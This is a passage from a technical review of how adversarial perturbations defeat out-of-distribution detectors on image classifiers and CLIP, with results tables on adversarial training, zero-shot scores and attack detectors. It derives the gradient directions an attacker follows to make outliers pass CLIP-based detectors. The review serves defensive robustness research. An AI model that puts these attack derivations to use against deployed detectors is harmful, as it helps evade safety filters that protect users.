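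Adversarial training gives MSP some direct protection on familiar images. If the worst loss around an image is L, the correct class keeps a probability of at least exp(−L) under every allowed perturbation, so MSP can't fall below that value. With L = 0.1, MSP stays above 0.90, and an inlier attack can't push the image below a threshold of 0.7. The bound relies on the true worst loss, which PGD may underestimate. Training directly lowers this loss only on training images, so test images benefit only as far as the robustness generalises.

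Energy gets no such protection, even on the training images, because a shift common to all the logits changes it without changing the loss.

The objective doesn't mention outliers at all. Suppose an image is a single number, with one class at −3, another at 3, and a budget of 1. The training loss then depends only on the network's output between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4. Three networks could all have a confidence near 1 in those two intervals and still treat an outlier at 6.5 differently:

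- One network stays confident for all larger numbers, so its MSP detector accepts the outlier without any attack.
- Another stays confident up to 5.5 and then drops to 0.5 by 6.5. Its detector rejects the outlier, but accepts it after a perturbation of 1.
- A third drops to 0.5 by 5 and stays there. Its detector rejects the outlier and every allowed perturbation of it.

All three have the same training loss. Azizmalayeri and colleagues give a similar illustration in two dimensions. They adversarially trained a network to classify points from several rectangles, each a separate class, and mapped the region that an MSP threshold would accept. They attribute the region's poor fit to the lack of outliers in training, and they say that adversarial training in general gives robustness only on the in-distribution set.

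A real network's outputs at 6.5 and 4 aren't independent, because the same weights produce both. Some of the robustness may therefore extend to outliers, but we would need to test the network to find out how much.

### One brightness level

Chen and colleagues adversarially trained DenseNets on each of their three training sets. They then attacked MSP as they had on the ordinary networks, perturbing both groups of images by up to 1/255. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained networks, and its last two columns give the classifier's results with and without an equally large attack on the classifier.

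| Training set | AUROC, untouched | AUROC, attacked | FPR95, untouched | FPR95, attacked | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.667 | 67% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.718 | 0.413 | 85% | 99.6% | 70.6% | 54.6% |
| Road signs | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.5% | 18% | 99.2% | 97.1% |

With ordinary training, the AUROC under attack was 0.103 on CIFAR-10, 0.024 on CIFAR-100 and 0.733 on road signs, so adversarial training improved it greatly on all three datasets. The loss in performance on unperturbed images was small. AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.872 on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on the other two datasets, while classification accuracy dropped by about one point on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on CIFAR-100.

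The results are less encouraging when measured by FPR95. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still gets 85% of attacked images right, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the perturbed CIFAR images also accepts 98.4% of the perturbed outliers. Training on perturbed outliers as well, which goes beyond post-hoc use, lowered this false positive rate to 54%.

### Why a robust classifier can still lack a usable threshold

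A geometric argument that Chen and colleagues do not make explains much of this. Suppose some allowed perturbation changes the predicted class of a familiar image. As the image changes gradually from the original to the perturbed version, it stays within the budget and the class probabilities change continuously, so at some point two classes must tie for the top. Two tied probabilities can't both exceed 0.5, so MSP is at most 0.5 there.

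An ideal inlier attack can therefore push MSP to 0.5 or below on every image whose class a classifier attack can flip. If more than 5% of familiar images are like this, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images under attack can't be higher than 0.5. An attacker then only has to raise an outlier's top probability above 0.5 for the detector to accept it.

This share is at least the gap between accuracy with and without an attack. On the adversarially trained networks, the gap was 8% for CIFAR-10 and 16% for CIFAR-100, and FPR95 was close to 100% for both. For road signs, the gap was 2%, which leaves room for a higher threshold, and FPR95 was 18%. The ordinary road-sign network had a gap of 11% and an FPR95 of 97.6%.

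The argument limits the threshold but not the outliers' scores. After outlier exposure on road signs, a classifier had a gap of 15% but an FPR95 of only 26%, because most outliers scored below even a low threshold. Adversarial training on familiar images does not directly keep outliers' scores below the threshold.

### Two to four brightness levels

On CIFAR-10, MSP on the adversarially trained network had an AUROC of 0.560 at 2/255, 0.499 at 3/255 and 0.480 at 4/255. At 4/255, even the best threshold had an average error rate of 41%, compared with 50% for accepting every input. On road signs, AUROC was 0.899, 0.809 and 0.812 at the same three perturbation sizes, but FPR95 was already 92% at 2/255.

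Chen and colleagues probably trained a new network for each of these budgets. Every network trained without perturbed images did worse at 4/255 than at 3/255, but several of those trained on perturbed images did better, which would be odd if one fixed network had faced both attacks. If they did train separate networks, the decline on CIFAR-10 isn't simply due to attacking beyond the budget used in training. They don't report AUROCs on unperturbed images at these budgets, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the decline comes from detection that was already weaker before the attack.

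### Eight brightness levels

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested standard adversarial training and helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a variant that aims to lose less accuracy on untouched images, both with a budget of 8/255. They computed the same four scores as on their ordinary transformers and used the same ten-step attack at 8/255. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight outlier sets, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100.

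| Training and score | Untouched | Familiar images perturbed | Outliers perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MSP | 0.735 / 0.603 | 0.462 / 0.324 | 0.442 / 0.250 | 0.174 / 0.085 |
| Standard, Mahalanobis | 0.771 / 0.649 | 0.429 / 0.278 | 0.527 / 0.357 | 0.232 / 0.108 |
| Standard, relative Mahalanobis | 0.836 / 0.700 | 0.436 / 0.366 | 0.523 / 0.363 | 0.151 / 0.136 |
| Standard, OpenMax | 0.805 / 0.650 | 0.468 / 0.319 | 0.508 / 0.350 | 0.208 / 0.132 |
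| HAT, MSP | 0.770 / 0.612 | 0.560 / 0.393 | 0.548 / 0.335 | 0.325 / 0.176 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 0.789 / 0.810 | 0.572 / 0.587 | 0.586 / 0.603 | 0.369 / 0.363 |
| HAT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.878 / 0.730 | 0.602 / 0.443 | 0.606 / 0.416 | 0.258 / 0.191 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 / 0.703 | 0.613 / 0.462 | 0.648 / 0.462 | 0.415 / 0.263 |

With standard adversarial training, one-sided attacks leave every score's AUROC close to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and well below it on CIFAR-100. HAT is better throughout, but its best one-sided result is 0.648, and no two-sided result reaches 0.5. The ordinary transformers had two-sided AUROCs of at most 0.037, so adversarial training reduces the damage, but the scores are still too weak to use.

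These figures should be close to the worst case, at least for HAT. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested attacks with 1 to 100 steps and found that 10 were enough for HAT, although attacks on their own discriminator needed 50.

More training on in-distribution images doesn't make the scores robust. OSAD, which adds denoising layers and further training tasks, did worse with MSP on CIFAR-10 than plain adversarial training in all four tests.

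The networks were somewhat robust to attacks with half the budget they were trained for. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, HAT had AUROCs between 0.658 and 0.764 under one-sided attacks and between 0.541 and 0.633 under two-sided ones. On CIFAR-100, only HAT with Mahalanobis distance stayed above 0.5 under two-sided attacks, at 0.596. An engineer who expects perturbations of 4/255 may therefore do better with a network trained for 8/255, but training for the larger budget worsens performance on unperturbed images.

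Adversarially trained classifiers were worse at detecting unperturbed outliers, even ones that look nothing like the training data. The ordinary transformer with the relative Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.987 between CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits from MNIST, while OpenMax had 0.804 with standard adversarial training and 0.750 with HAT. With standard adversarial training, perturbing the digits lowered the AUROC only from 0.804 to 0.729, while perturbing Tiny ImageNet photographs lowered it from 0.810 to 0.455. One reason may be that MNIST images are mostly black, and a perturbation can only raise a pixel value of 0.

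Results were worse when the training set was Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With standard adversarial training, the AUROC without an attack was 0.557 for MSP and 0.397 for Mahalanobis distance, so the distance score tended to rank outliers as more familiar than the training classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues link detection to classification, which is also unsolved at this scale, and cite an accuracy below 20% for classifiers on this dataset under attack at 8/255.

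### A smaller shift and a smaller gap

The bell-curve formula separates what adversarial training does to the attack from what it does to the detector. For MSP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gives these gaps between the two groups' average scores and these shifts under attack, in units of the groups' combined spread:

| Network | Gap, untouched | Shift from perturbing familiar images | Shift from perturbing outliers |
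|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.96 | 2.09 | 2.91 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| HAT | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

A one-sided attack drives the AUROC below 0.5 when the shift is larger than the gap. Standard adversarial training cut both shifts to between a quarter and a third of their former size, but it cut the gap by about as much, so the shifts are still large enough to close it. With HAT, the shifts are slightly smaller than the gap, and the one-sided AUROCs are slightly above 0.5.

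Adversarial training reduced the score shift from perturbing outliers at least as much as the shift from perturbing in-distribution images. This goes against the description of adversarial training as robust only on the in-distribution set, because the network became less sensitive around outliers even though its training loss never included one. However, the training objective did not separate the outliers from the in-distribution images.

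Some of the difference may be due to architecture, because the ordinary networks were vision transformers and the adversarially trained ones were not. Chen and colleagues' networks avoid this problem because they share one architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, adversarial training cut the combined shift caused by perturbing both groups from 2.64 to 0.70, but cut the gap between them only from 1.38 to 1.14. This explains why the small budget gives the better trade-off. On CIFAR-100, the combined shift fell from 2.56 to 0.80 and the gap stayed at 0.58. The shift still exceeded the gap because MSP had separated CIFAR-100 from its outliers poorly from the start.

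The reason the gap shrinks is less clear. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of the faint patterns ordinary networks use are real evidence about the class. If so, a network trained to ignore them may also have less evidence that an image is familiar. A simpler possibility is that adversarial training makes the network less confident on familiar images, which brings their top probabilities closer to those of outliers.

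### When is the exchange worthwhile?

Whether to accept weaker detection on ordinary outliers depends on how many outliers somebody has tampered with. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so if a share q of the outliers is perturbed and the rest are untouched, the overall figure is

(1 − q) · AUROC(untouched) + q · AUROC(outliers perturbed)

For OpenMax on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary transformer drops from 0.984 at q = 0 to 0.291 at q = 1, and HAT drops from 0.821 to 0.648. The two are equal when q is about 0.31, and below that share the ordinary transformer ranks images better on average. The two are equal at 0.31 for relative Mahalanobis, 0.35 for MSP and 0.69 for Mahalanobis distance.

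Few systems would see a third of their outliers perturbed in normal use. But an average is the wrong measure if one accepted outlier can cause an accident, or if an attacker can keep submitting images until one passes. Performance under attack matters most in those cases, and even HAT's best figure, 0.648, wouldn't stop such an attacker. The case for a robust backbone is stronger at small perturbation budgets, where Chen and colleagues' networks lost little performance on untouched images.

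### What adversarial training costs on ImageNet

The CIFAR results don't show whether the loss on untouched images also occurs on large photographs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured it on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. The study ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, with eight outlier sets that ranged from classes close to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic test images. None of the networks had been trained for OOD detection. Because they shared the same architecture and training data, differences in detection between the networks come from the training method.

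Fifteen of the networks came from a series built for adversarial training, including a control with a perturbation budget of zero. Ten, including the control, used a Euclidean budget, and the other five capped the change to each pixel value. The table shows the control and four of those five, with budgets in brightness levels and AUROC averaged over all detectors and outlier sets.

| Budget in training | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC, untouched |
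|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 73.8% | 0.873 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 0.834 |
| 4 | 63.9% | 0.803 |
| 8 | 54.6% | 0.706 |

Detection fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, by 9 points at a budget of four levels and 18 at eight. Very small Euclidean budgets barely changed detection, with AUROC between 0.884 and 0.889 for budgets up to 0.05.

Accuracy and detection fell together, partly because detectors tend to score misclassified familiar images as less familiar than correctly classified ones. A network that makes more mistakes therefore has more familiar images that look like outliers. Averaged over the 56 networks, MSP had an AUROC of 0.907 when Krumpl and colleagues compared outliers with correctly classified images, and 0.677 when they compared them with misclassified ones.

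These two figures give a rough estimate of the effect, because the overall AUROC is their average, weighted by the shares of correctly and incorrectly classified images. It would be 0.85 at 75.9% accuracy and 0.80 at 54.6%. More mistakes would therefore lower MSP's AUROC by about 5 points, much less than the 18-point average drop across detectors. The rest must come from outliers being harder to separate from both groups of images. Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training compresses the margins between logits, which fits the smaller gap on CIFAR-10.

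The loss also depends on the detector. Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, most of them adversarially trained, detection improved steeply with accuracy for MSP and GEN but only modestly for the nearest-neighbour score and fDBD. Distance-based scores are therefore less affected when robust training lowers accuracy. The Gram score had an AUROC of 0.897 for both correctly classified and misclassified images, and it ranked second of the 21 detectors over all 56 networks.

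High accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection either. Among networks above the standard accuracy of 76.2%, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, and the most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 0.743. The drop in accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how adversarial training affects a detector.

Krumpl and colleagues did not attack any of the detectors, so their results show the drawbacks of a robust ImageNet backbone but not how much it protects against attacks on the detector. The CIFAR figures are a poor substitute for that missing measurement, because image size and the number of classes both affect how easily a score changes.

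### Is the information gone from the robust features?

An experiment by Azizmalayeri and colleagues locates the weakness. Their discriminator, ATD, takes its features from a frozen classifier. It trains on food photographs from Food-101 and on artificial feature vectors from a generator, so it isn't a post-hoc detector. Because the feature extractor is separate, though, they could replace it and keep the rest.

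The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the first two columns, "perturbed" means that the discriminator trained on perturbed images.

| Feature extractor | Discriminator's training | Untouched | Familiar images perturbed | Outliers perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Perturbed | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
| HAT classifier | Untouched | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.511 |
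| HAT classifier | Perturbed | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The discriminator failed on ordinary features even though its training included perturbed images. The matching argument for distance scores explains this failure because it applies to any function of the features, trained or not. Training on perturbed images also hurts, because it gives nearly identical features opposite labels. This may be why the discriminator's AUROC was only 0.706 even on unperturbed images.

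On HAT features, a discriminator trained only on unperturbed images had a much higher AUROC of 0.720 against perturbed outliers. Training it on perturbed images raised the AUROC to 0.862. Most of the improvement over 0.147 therefore comes from the feature extractor.

This partly supports the idea that detectors inherit their classifier's brittleness. A detector that uses fragile features will be fragile too, so making it robust almost requires a robust backbone. Alternatively, a detector can skip the feature extractor and work directly on pixels. Two versions of ATD that did this had AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.771 with perturbed outliers, lower than ATD on robust features but far higher than on ordinary ones.

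However, robust features did not make the post-hoc scores robust. With HAT training, the four scores had AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.878 on untouched images and 0.548 to 0.648 with perturbed outliers. The discriminator trained on untouched images had AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.720, respectively, on features from a network trained the same way. At least on CIFAR-10, familiar images and outliers therefore still differed after adversarial training, but MSP, OpenMax and the Mahalanobis scores did not capture much of that difference.

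ATD faced a longer attack than the post-hoc scores did, but the comparison is still unfair to them because they used no outlier data. ATD's discriminator learned from examples of outliers, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues used another outlier set, SVHN, to choose the best version during training. A discriminator trained on food photographs might also do less well on outliers that resemble neither food nor the generator's output, although ATD beat the other methods on every test set in the comparison, from bird photographs to digits.

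AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks and keeps the most damaging result for each image, lowered ATD's two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.693 to 0.688, so ATD's figures did not depend on a weak attack. Among the perturbations transferred from other detectors, those computed on a HAT classifier with OpenMax did the most damage, as one would expect if ATD still shares some weaknesses with the network that supplies its features.

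## Is zero-shot detection with vision-language models any safer?

A zero-shot detector uses a list of class names instead of a classifier trained on the familiar classes. A vision-language model, trained on pictures and their captions, measures how well a new picture fits those names. The best-known such model is CLIP. Its detection scores do well on natural outliers, but only one published attack seems to have targeted such a score directly. In that attack, which Fort carried out in 2022, CLIP's detection performance fell more than that of any other method he tested.

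### One space for pictures and words

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a phrase directly. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025). Each training batch holds N pictures and their N captions. The loss pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other N − 1 captions, and it does the same for each caption against the pictures.

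Let v be the embedding of a picture and t the embedding of a phrase, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is v·t, the sum of the products of matching entries. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

To classify a picture, a program puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", computes the text embeddings t₁ to t_K, and uses

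zᵢ = v·tᵢ / τ

as the logits. The temperature τ is a small number that CLIP learned in training. Softmax then gives the class probabilities as usual. *NegRefine* (2025), which refines one of these detectors, defines zero-shot detection as deciding from CLIP and the class names alone whether a picture belongs to one of the named classes.

### Three ways to score a picture against words

Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores an image by its largest softmax probability over the familiar class names. It is MSP with the image's similarities to those names as the logits, although the temperature can differ from the one CLIP learned.

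Fort and colleagues had proposed a score in 2021 that also uses words for the outliers. The engineer lists in-words, which describe the familiar classes, and out-words, which describe what the detector should reject:

score = max over in-words of v·t − max over out-words of v·t

Negative-label methods extend this to outliers that nobody can name in advance. NegLabel (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds labels for concepts outside the familiar classes, and CLIPN (Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that contain a negation. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, describe a common form with K familiar prompts and M extra ones, which can be as vague as "an unrelated object":

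S = exp(v·t_best / τ) / Σ exp(v·tⱼ / τ), summed over all K + M prompts

Here t_best is the familiar prompt that fits best. The formula is the same as MCM's except for the longer sum.

In a made-up example, "crab" and "rocket" are the familiar classes, "airplane" and "ship" are the out-words or negative labels, and τ is 0.05. The last row shows the airplane image after a perturbation that raises its similarity to "rocket" and lowers its similarity to "airplane".

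| Picture | crab | rocket | airplane | ship | MCM | In-words minus out-words | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Airplane | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Airplane, perturbed | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

MCM separates the two untouched pictures poorly because it only compares how well a picture fits each familiar name relative to the others, and an airplane clearly fits "rocket" better than "crab". The extra words widen the gap between the two pictures' scores. After the attack, all three scores rate the airplane about as familiar as the crab, or more so.

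### What the attacker differentiates

The text embeddings don't depend on the picture, so an attacker can compute them once and treat them as constants. Only v changes with the pixels. For each of the three scores, the gradient of the score (or of its logarithm) has the same sign pattern as the gradient of v·d, where d is a direction in the embedding space:

| Score | Direction d |
|---|---|
| MCM | t_top − Σ pⱼtⱼ, over the familiar names |
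| In-words minus out-words | t_in − t_out, for the best-fitting word of each kind |
| Negative labels | t_best − Σ pⱼtⱼ, over all names |

The pⱼ are the softmax probabilities at the current picture, so the attacker updates d after each step. Everything else is ordinary PGD.

White-box access is a milder assumption here than for most detectors, because the attacker needs only CLIP's public weights and the class names, which can often be guessed, and no statistics of the training features. Keeping the exact prompts secret doesn't prevent an attack that matches embeddings, as with distance scores, because an airplane image with the same embedding as a crab image gets the same score whatever the prompts are.

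The image embedding v doesn't have to move far. Suppose the embeddings of the in-word and the out-word have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The difference t_in − t_out then has length √(2 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63. Raising the airplane's score from −0.04 to 0.08 requires moving v by at least 0.12 / 0.63 = 0.19. After a move of 0.19, v still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its starting point.

Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, summarise research that attributes part of CLIP's fragility as a classifier to the text embeddings of different classes being too close together. Closer embeddings make d shorter, so a given shift in v changes the score less. But they also shrink the gap between familiar images and outliers, so it isn't clear whether they make detection easier to attack.

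Adding thousands of negative labels helps less than you might expect, because every similarity is a weighted sum of the same entries of the image embedding v. If v has 512 entries, at most 512 of the similarities to ten thousand labels are linearly independent, and an attacker who moves v towards the embedding of a familiar picture changes all the similarities together.

### CLIP at one brightness level

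Fort applied the in-word and out-word score to CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the standard near-outlier test, with the CIFAR-100 class names as in-words and the CIFAR-10 class names as out-words. He used the same attack as on his transformer, perturbing 128 CIFAR-10 images.

CLIP's AUROC was 0.947 without an attack, and Fort reports only that it was below 0.10 at 1/255. His transformer classifier fell from 0.943 to 0.275 with MSP and kept a higher AUROC with either Mahalanobis score. He calls CLIP "by far the least robust technique" in the study. The bell-curve conversion gives CLIP a shift of more than 2.9, compared with 2.18 for MSP on the same task. The two started at almost the same AUROC, so the starting point doesn't explain the difference.

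A stronger attack than his could only lower the figure. The sample is small, but 128 pictures are plenty to establish a fall from 0.95 to less than 0.10. What the result says about other zero-shot detectors is less certain:

- Fort tested one CLIP model and doesn't specify which. CLIP models differ in architecture and training data.
- The detector had the exact names of the outlier classes. An engineer who doesn't know what outliers to expect has to use MCM or generic negative labels, and Fort attacked neither.
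- He perturbed only the outliers in the AUROC test, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker can make CLIP reject familiar pictures.
- He didn't repeat the CLIP attack on the original 32 × 32 files, where his attack on the Mahalanobis score did little damage.

The comparison also changes both the score and the encoder. MSP and the Mahalanobis scores ran on a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, while the zero-shot score ran on CLIP's image encoder. CLIP's result could be worse because similarities to words are easy to manipulate, because its encoder is more sensitive to pixel changes, or both. Computing a Mahalanobis distance on CLIP's image embeddings under the same attack would help separate these explanations.

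As of October 2026, no published work appears to have optimized a perturbation against MCM, NegLabel or CLIPN. The gradient argument gives a strong reason to expect all three to fail under a small perturbation, but it doesn't determine how small.

### Natural outliers, random noise and changed prompts

The larger studies of zero-shot detection use unperturbed images. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) ran MCM on 51 zero-shot CLIP models, with ImageNet as the in-distribution set and five natural outlier sets. Among models trained on the same source of data, those that classified ImageNet more accurately also detected outliers better. At equal accuracy, models trained on WIT, OpenAI's original collection, detected outliers better than models trained on the public LAION collection on three of the five sets. Because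 results vary this much between models even on unperturbed images, figures from one unnamed model are weak evidence about CLIP in general.

Lee and colleagues perturbed images with ordinary noise and common corruptions, and they conclude that zero-shot detection is resilient to image noise but very sensitive to the wording of its prompts. However, random noise moves a detector's score far less than changes that follow the score's gradient. Lee and colleagues claim resilience to any "bounded image noise" added to a typical image, but Fort's optimized perturbations are also bounded, so the claim can't hold for optimized noise.

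Sensitivity to prompt wording is a different risk from image perturbations, because the engineer normally writes the prompts and an attacker who controls only the image can't change them. This sensitivity still complicates robustness tests, since a detector might fail under attack with one set of prompts and resist slightly better with another.

Two studies with similar titles test detectors that don't compare images with text. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) directly attacks a novelty detector whose score is a nearest-neighbour distance, and "zero-shot" there means using features from a pretrained network without further training. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) also attacks a nearest-neighbour score, used to detect manufacturing defects and similar anomalies. PGD lowered its AUROC from above 0.75 to between about 0.21 and 0.34 on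 three datasets. Both studies confirm that large pretrained networks don't protect distance scores.

### Encoders fine-tuned to resist attack

Researchers have put far more work into making CLIP robust as a classifier than as an out-of-distribution detector. The main approach is adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains the image encoder on perturbed images and leaves the text encoder fixed.

TeCoA, from Mao and colleagues, trains the encoder so that a perturbed picture still fits the text embedding of its correct class better than those of other classes. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses neither labels nor text. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one, it solves

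minimize over f the average, over training pictures x, of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

so the new embedding of a perturbed picture should stay close to the original embedding of the untouched one.

*Robust CLIP* compares the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two 100-step attacks on the predicted class. Plain CLIP "breaks completely" at both perturbation budgets. TeCoA did best on ImageNet, where it was trained with labels, but lost a lot of accuracy on unperturbed images from the other datasets. FARE kept much more of that accuracy. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also describes TeCoA as generalizing poorly beyond its fine-tuning data.

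All of these are classification results. Neither TeCoA nor FARE seems to have been tested in published work with a zero-shot OOD score under attack. The closest work is *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), which uses fine-tuned CLIP encoders to find similar images and applies this to detecting explicit images altered to evade a filter. Attackers have a clear motive in that task, but the method compares images with other images and looks for one known kind of content. The paper presents the filter as a proof of concept in synthetic scenarios.

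FARE's objective is nevertheless better suited to detection than ordinary adversarial training, which constrains the network only around in-distribution images. FARE constrains it around every image in its training set, and the engineer decides which images count as in-distribution only later, by choosing text prompts. If a perturbation moves the normalized image embedding by at most r, the embedding's cosine similarity with any phrase changes by at most r. This bound would apply to MCM, out-words and negative labels.

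The required r is small, however. In the crab and airplane example, a threshold halfway between the scores of 0.08 and −0.04 leaves each picture a margin of 0.06. If every in-word embedding is 0.63 away from every out-word embedding, the verdict is certain to hold only if r is below 0.06 / 0.63, or about 0.095. This means the perturbed embedding must have a cosine similarity above 0.995 with the original. A robust classifier can tolerate larger movements as long as the correct name still scores highest.

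Detection on unperturbed images might also get worse. Encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE lose accuracy, and in Tu and colleagues' comparison, less accurate models tended to be worse at detection. But that trend held among ordinary zero-shot models and was much less clear among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it can't predict how much detection would suffer with TeCoA or FARE.

### Counterattacks at test time

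Xing and colleagues leave CLIP's weights alone and change the picture just before classification. Their method relies on an oddity of attacked pictures that they call false stability. When they added a little random noise, the embeddings of attacked pictures moved less than those of clean ones. They measure this as

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

for random noise n. If the ratio is at least 0.2, the method returns the picture with only the random noise added. If it is lower, the method runs two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, with a budget of 4/255. It then adds a weighted average of the perturbations from the start and the two steps. With the published settings, about 87% of the weight falls on the last one.

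On 16 classification datasets, this defence made CLIP more robust with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The attacks maximized CLIP's classification loss without accounting for the defence. Xing and colleagues cite work showing that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences.

It is unclear whether the method would help detection. False stability appears in images attacked through the classification loss, and an outlier optimized against an in-word and out-word score may not show it. The counterattack also has no target and only moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it. That may be enough to correct a misclassification with a narrow margin. But an in-distribution image that an attacker has made look like an outlier needs to move back towards its class name, and a push in another direction could leave it looking just as much like an outlier.

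An attack on CLIP's classification can also change the confidence that MCM depends on. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at 1/255 and found that CLIP was often less uncertain about the attacked pictures than about the clean ones. A detector that relies on uncertainty would tend to accept the misclassified pictures. The experiment attacked the predicted label on pictures from familiar classes, so it doesn't show whether an outlier can get past the detector.

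### CLIP as an alarm for attacked pictures

Two proposals from 2026 use CLIP to flag attacked images. Both count it as correct when the detector rejects an attacked image of a familiar object, as Lorenz and colleagues' benchmark does.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares each picture with ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It uses 200 clean pictures to find the typical similarities and the direction in which they vary most, then scores a new picture by its position along that direction. The attacks targeted four ordinary classifiers, and those with a perturbation limit used 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was between 0.954 and 0.997 for PGD, but only 0.628 to 0.863 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a change that is small in Euclidean distance. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations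 follow the edges in the picture and look less like noise.

CLIP itself was never the target in these tests. The perturbations disturbed its embedding only as a side effect, and an attacker who knew about the detector could prevent that. If wⱼ is the weight of phrase j along the chosen direction, and mⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of its similarities on clean pictures, the score is

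Σ wⱼ (v·tⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ = v·(Σ wⱼtⱼ / σⱼ) − constant

This is again the product of v with a known direction, which stays fixed throughout the attack. An attacker could add the product's gradient to that of the classifier's loss, as Gursoy and Mansard did for their own detector, but Krakover and colleagues did not try this. The choice of words also matters a great deal. They chose the phrases by their performance on a validation set, and the near-synonym "A noisy image" failed for every attack.

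Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, did attack CLIP. Their detector measures a picture's similarity to 70 general phrases, reduces those similarities to 43 numbers, and feeds them to a small network trained on clean and attacked pictures. In the standard test, the attacks aimed only at CLIP's predicted class, and PGD had a budget of about 8 to 10 brightness levels. In another test, the attack took the detector into account. They also ran that test on a Mahalanobis detector that uses CLIP's embeddings. The table gives the AUROC with the same kind of image encoder, ViT-B/16. "Flow" is an attack that warps the picture slightly without changing its colours.

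| Pictures and attack | New detector, attack on class only | New detector, detector-aware attack | Mahalanobis, detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.741 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.640 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.814 | 0.741 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 | 0.686 |

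The detector lost between 12 and 23 points but stayed well above chance. How robust this shows it to be depends on the strength of the attack, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about. They don't give the objective that combined the classifier and the detector, or the share of altered pictures that still fooled CLIP. A poorly balanced attack could produce the same figures. The Mahalanobis results are another reason for caution, since direct attacks have pushed similar scores far below 0.5 on other networks, although those attacks didn't also have to change the predicted class.

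Neither proposal includes a test on outliers perturbed to look in-distribution. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, so an unaltered photograph of an unknown object counts as clean under its training labels.

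## Can a better score repair the fault without retraining?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy, and many people who use a published network can't retrain it at all. Several proposals therefore change only how the detector computes its score. Most reduce the damage from small perturbations, but there is little evidence that they would withstand an attacker who targets the whole detector. One of them, TriScore, failed outright when tested against such an attack.

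### Averaging two detectors

Fort averaged the scores of two detectors that run on different networks, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. One network was the ViT-L/16 transformer from his other tests, here with 224 × 224 inputs. The other was R50+ViT-L/32, a hybrid that puts a transformer on top of a ResNet-50. The attack followed the gradient of the averaged score, so it targeted both detectors together. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 with 128 perturbed outliers.

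| Score | Perturbation | ViT-L/16 | R50+ViT-L/32 | Average of both |
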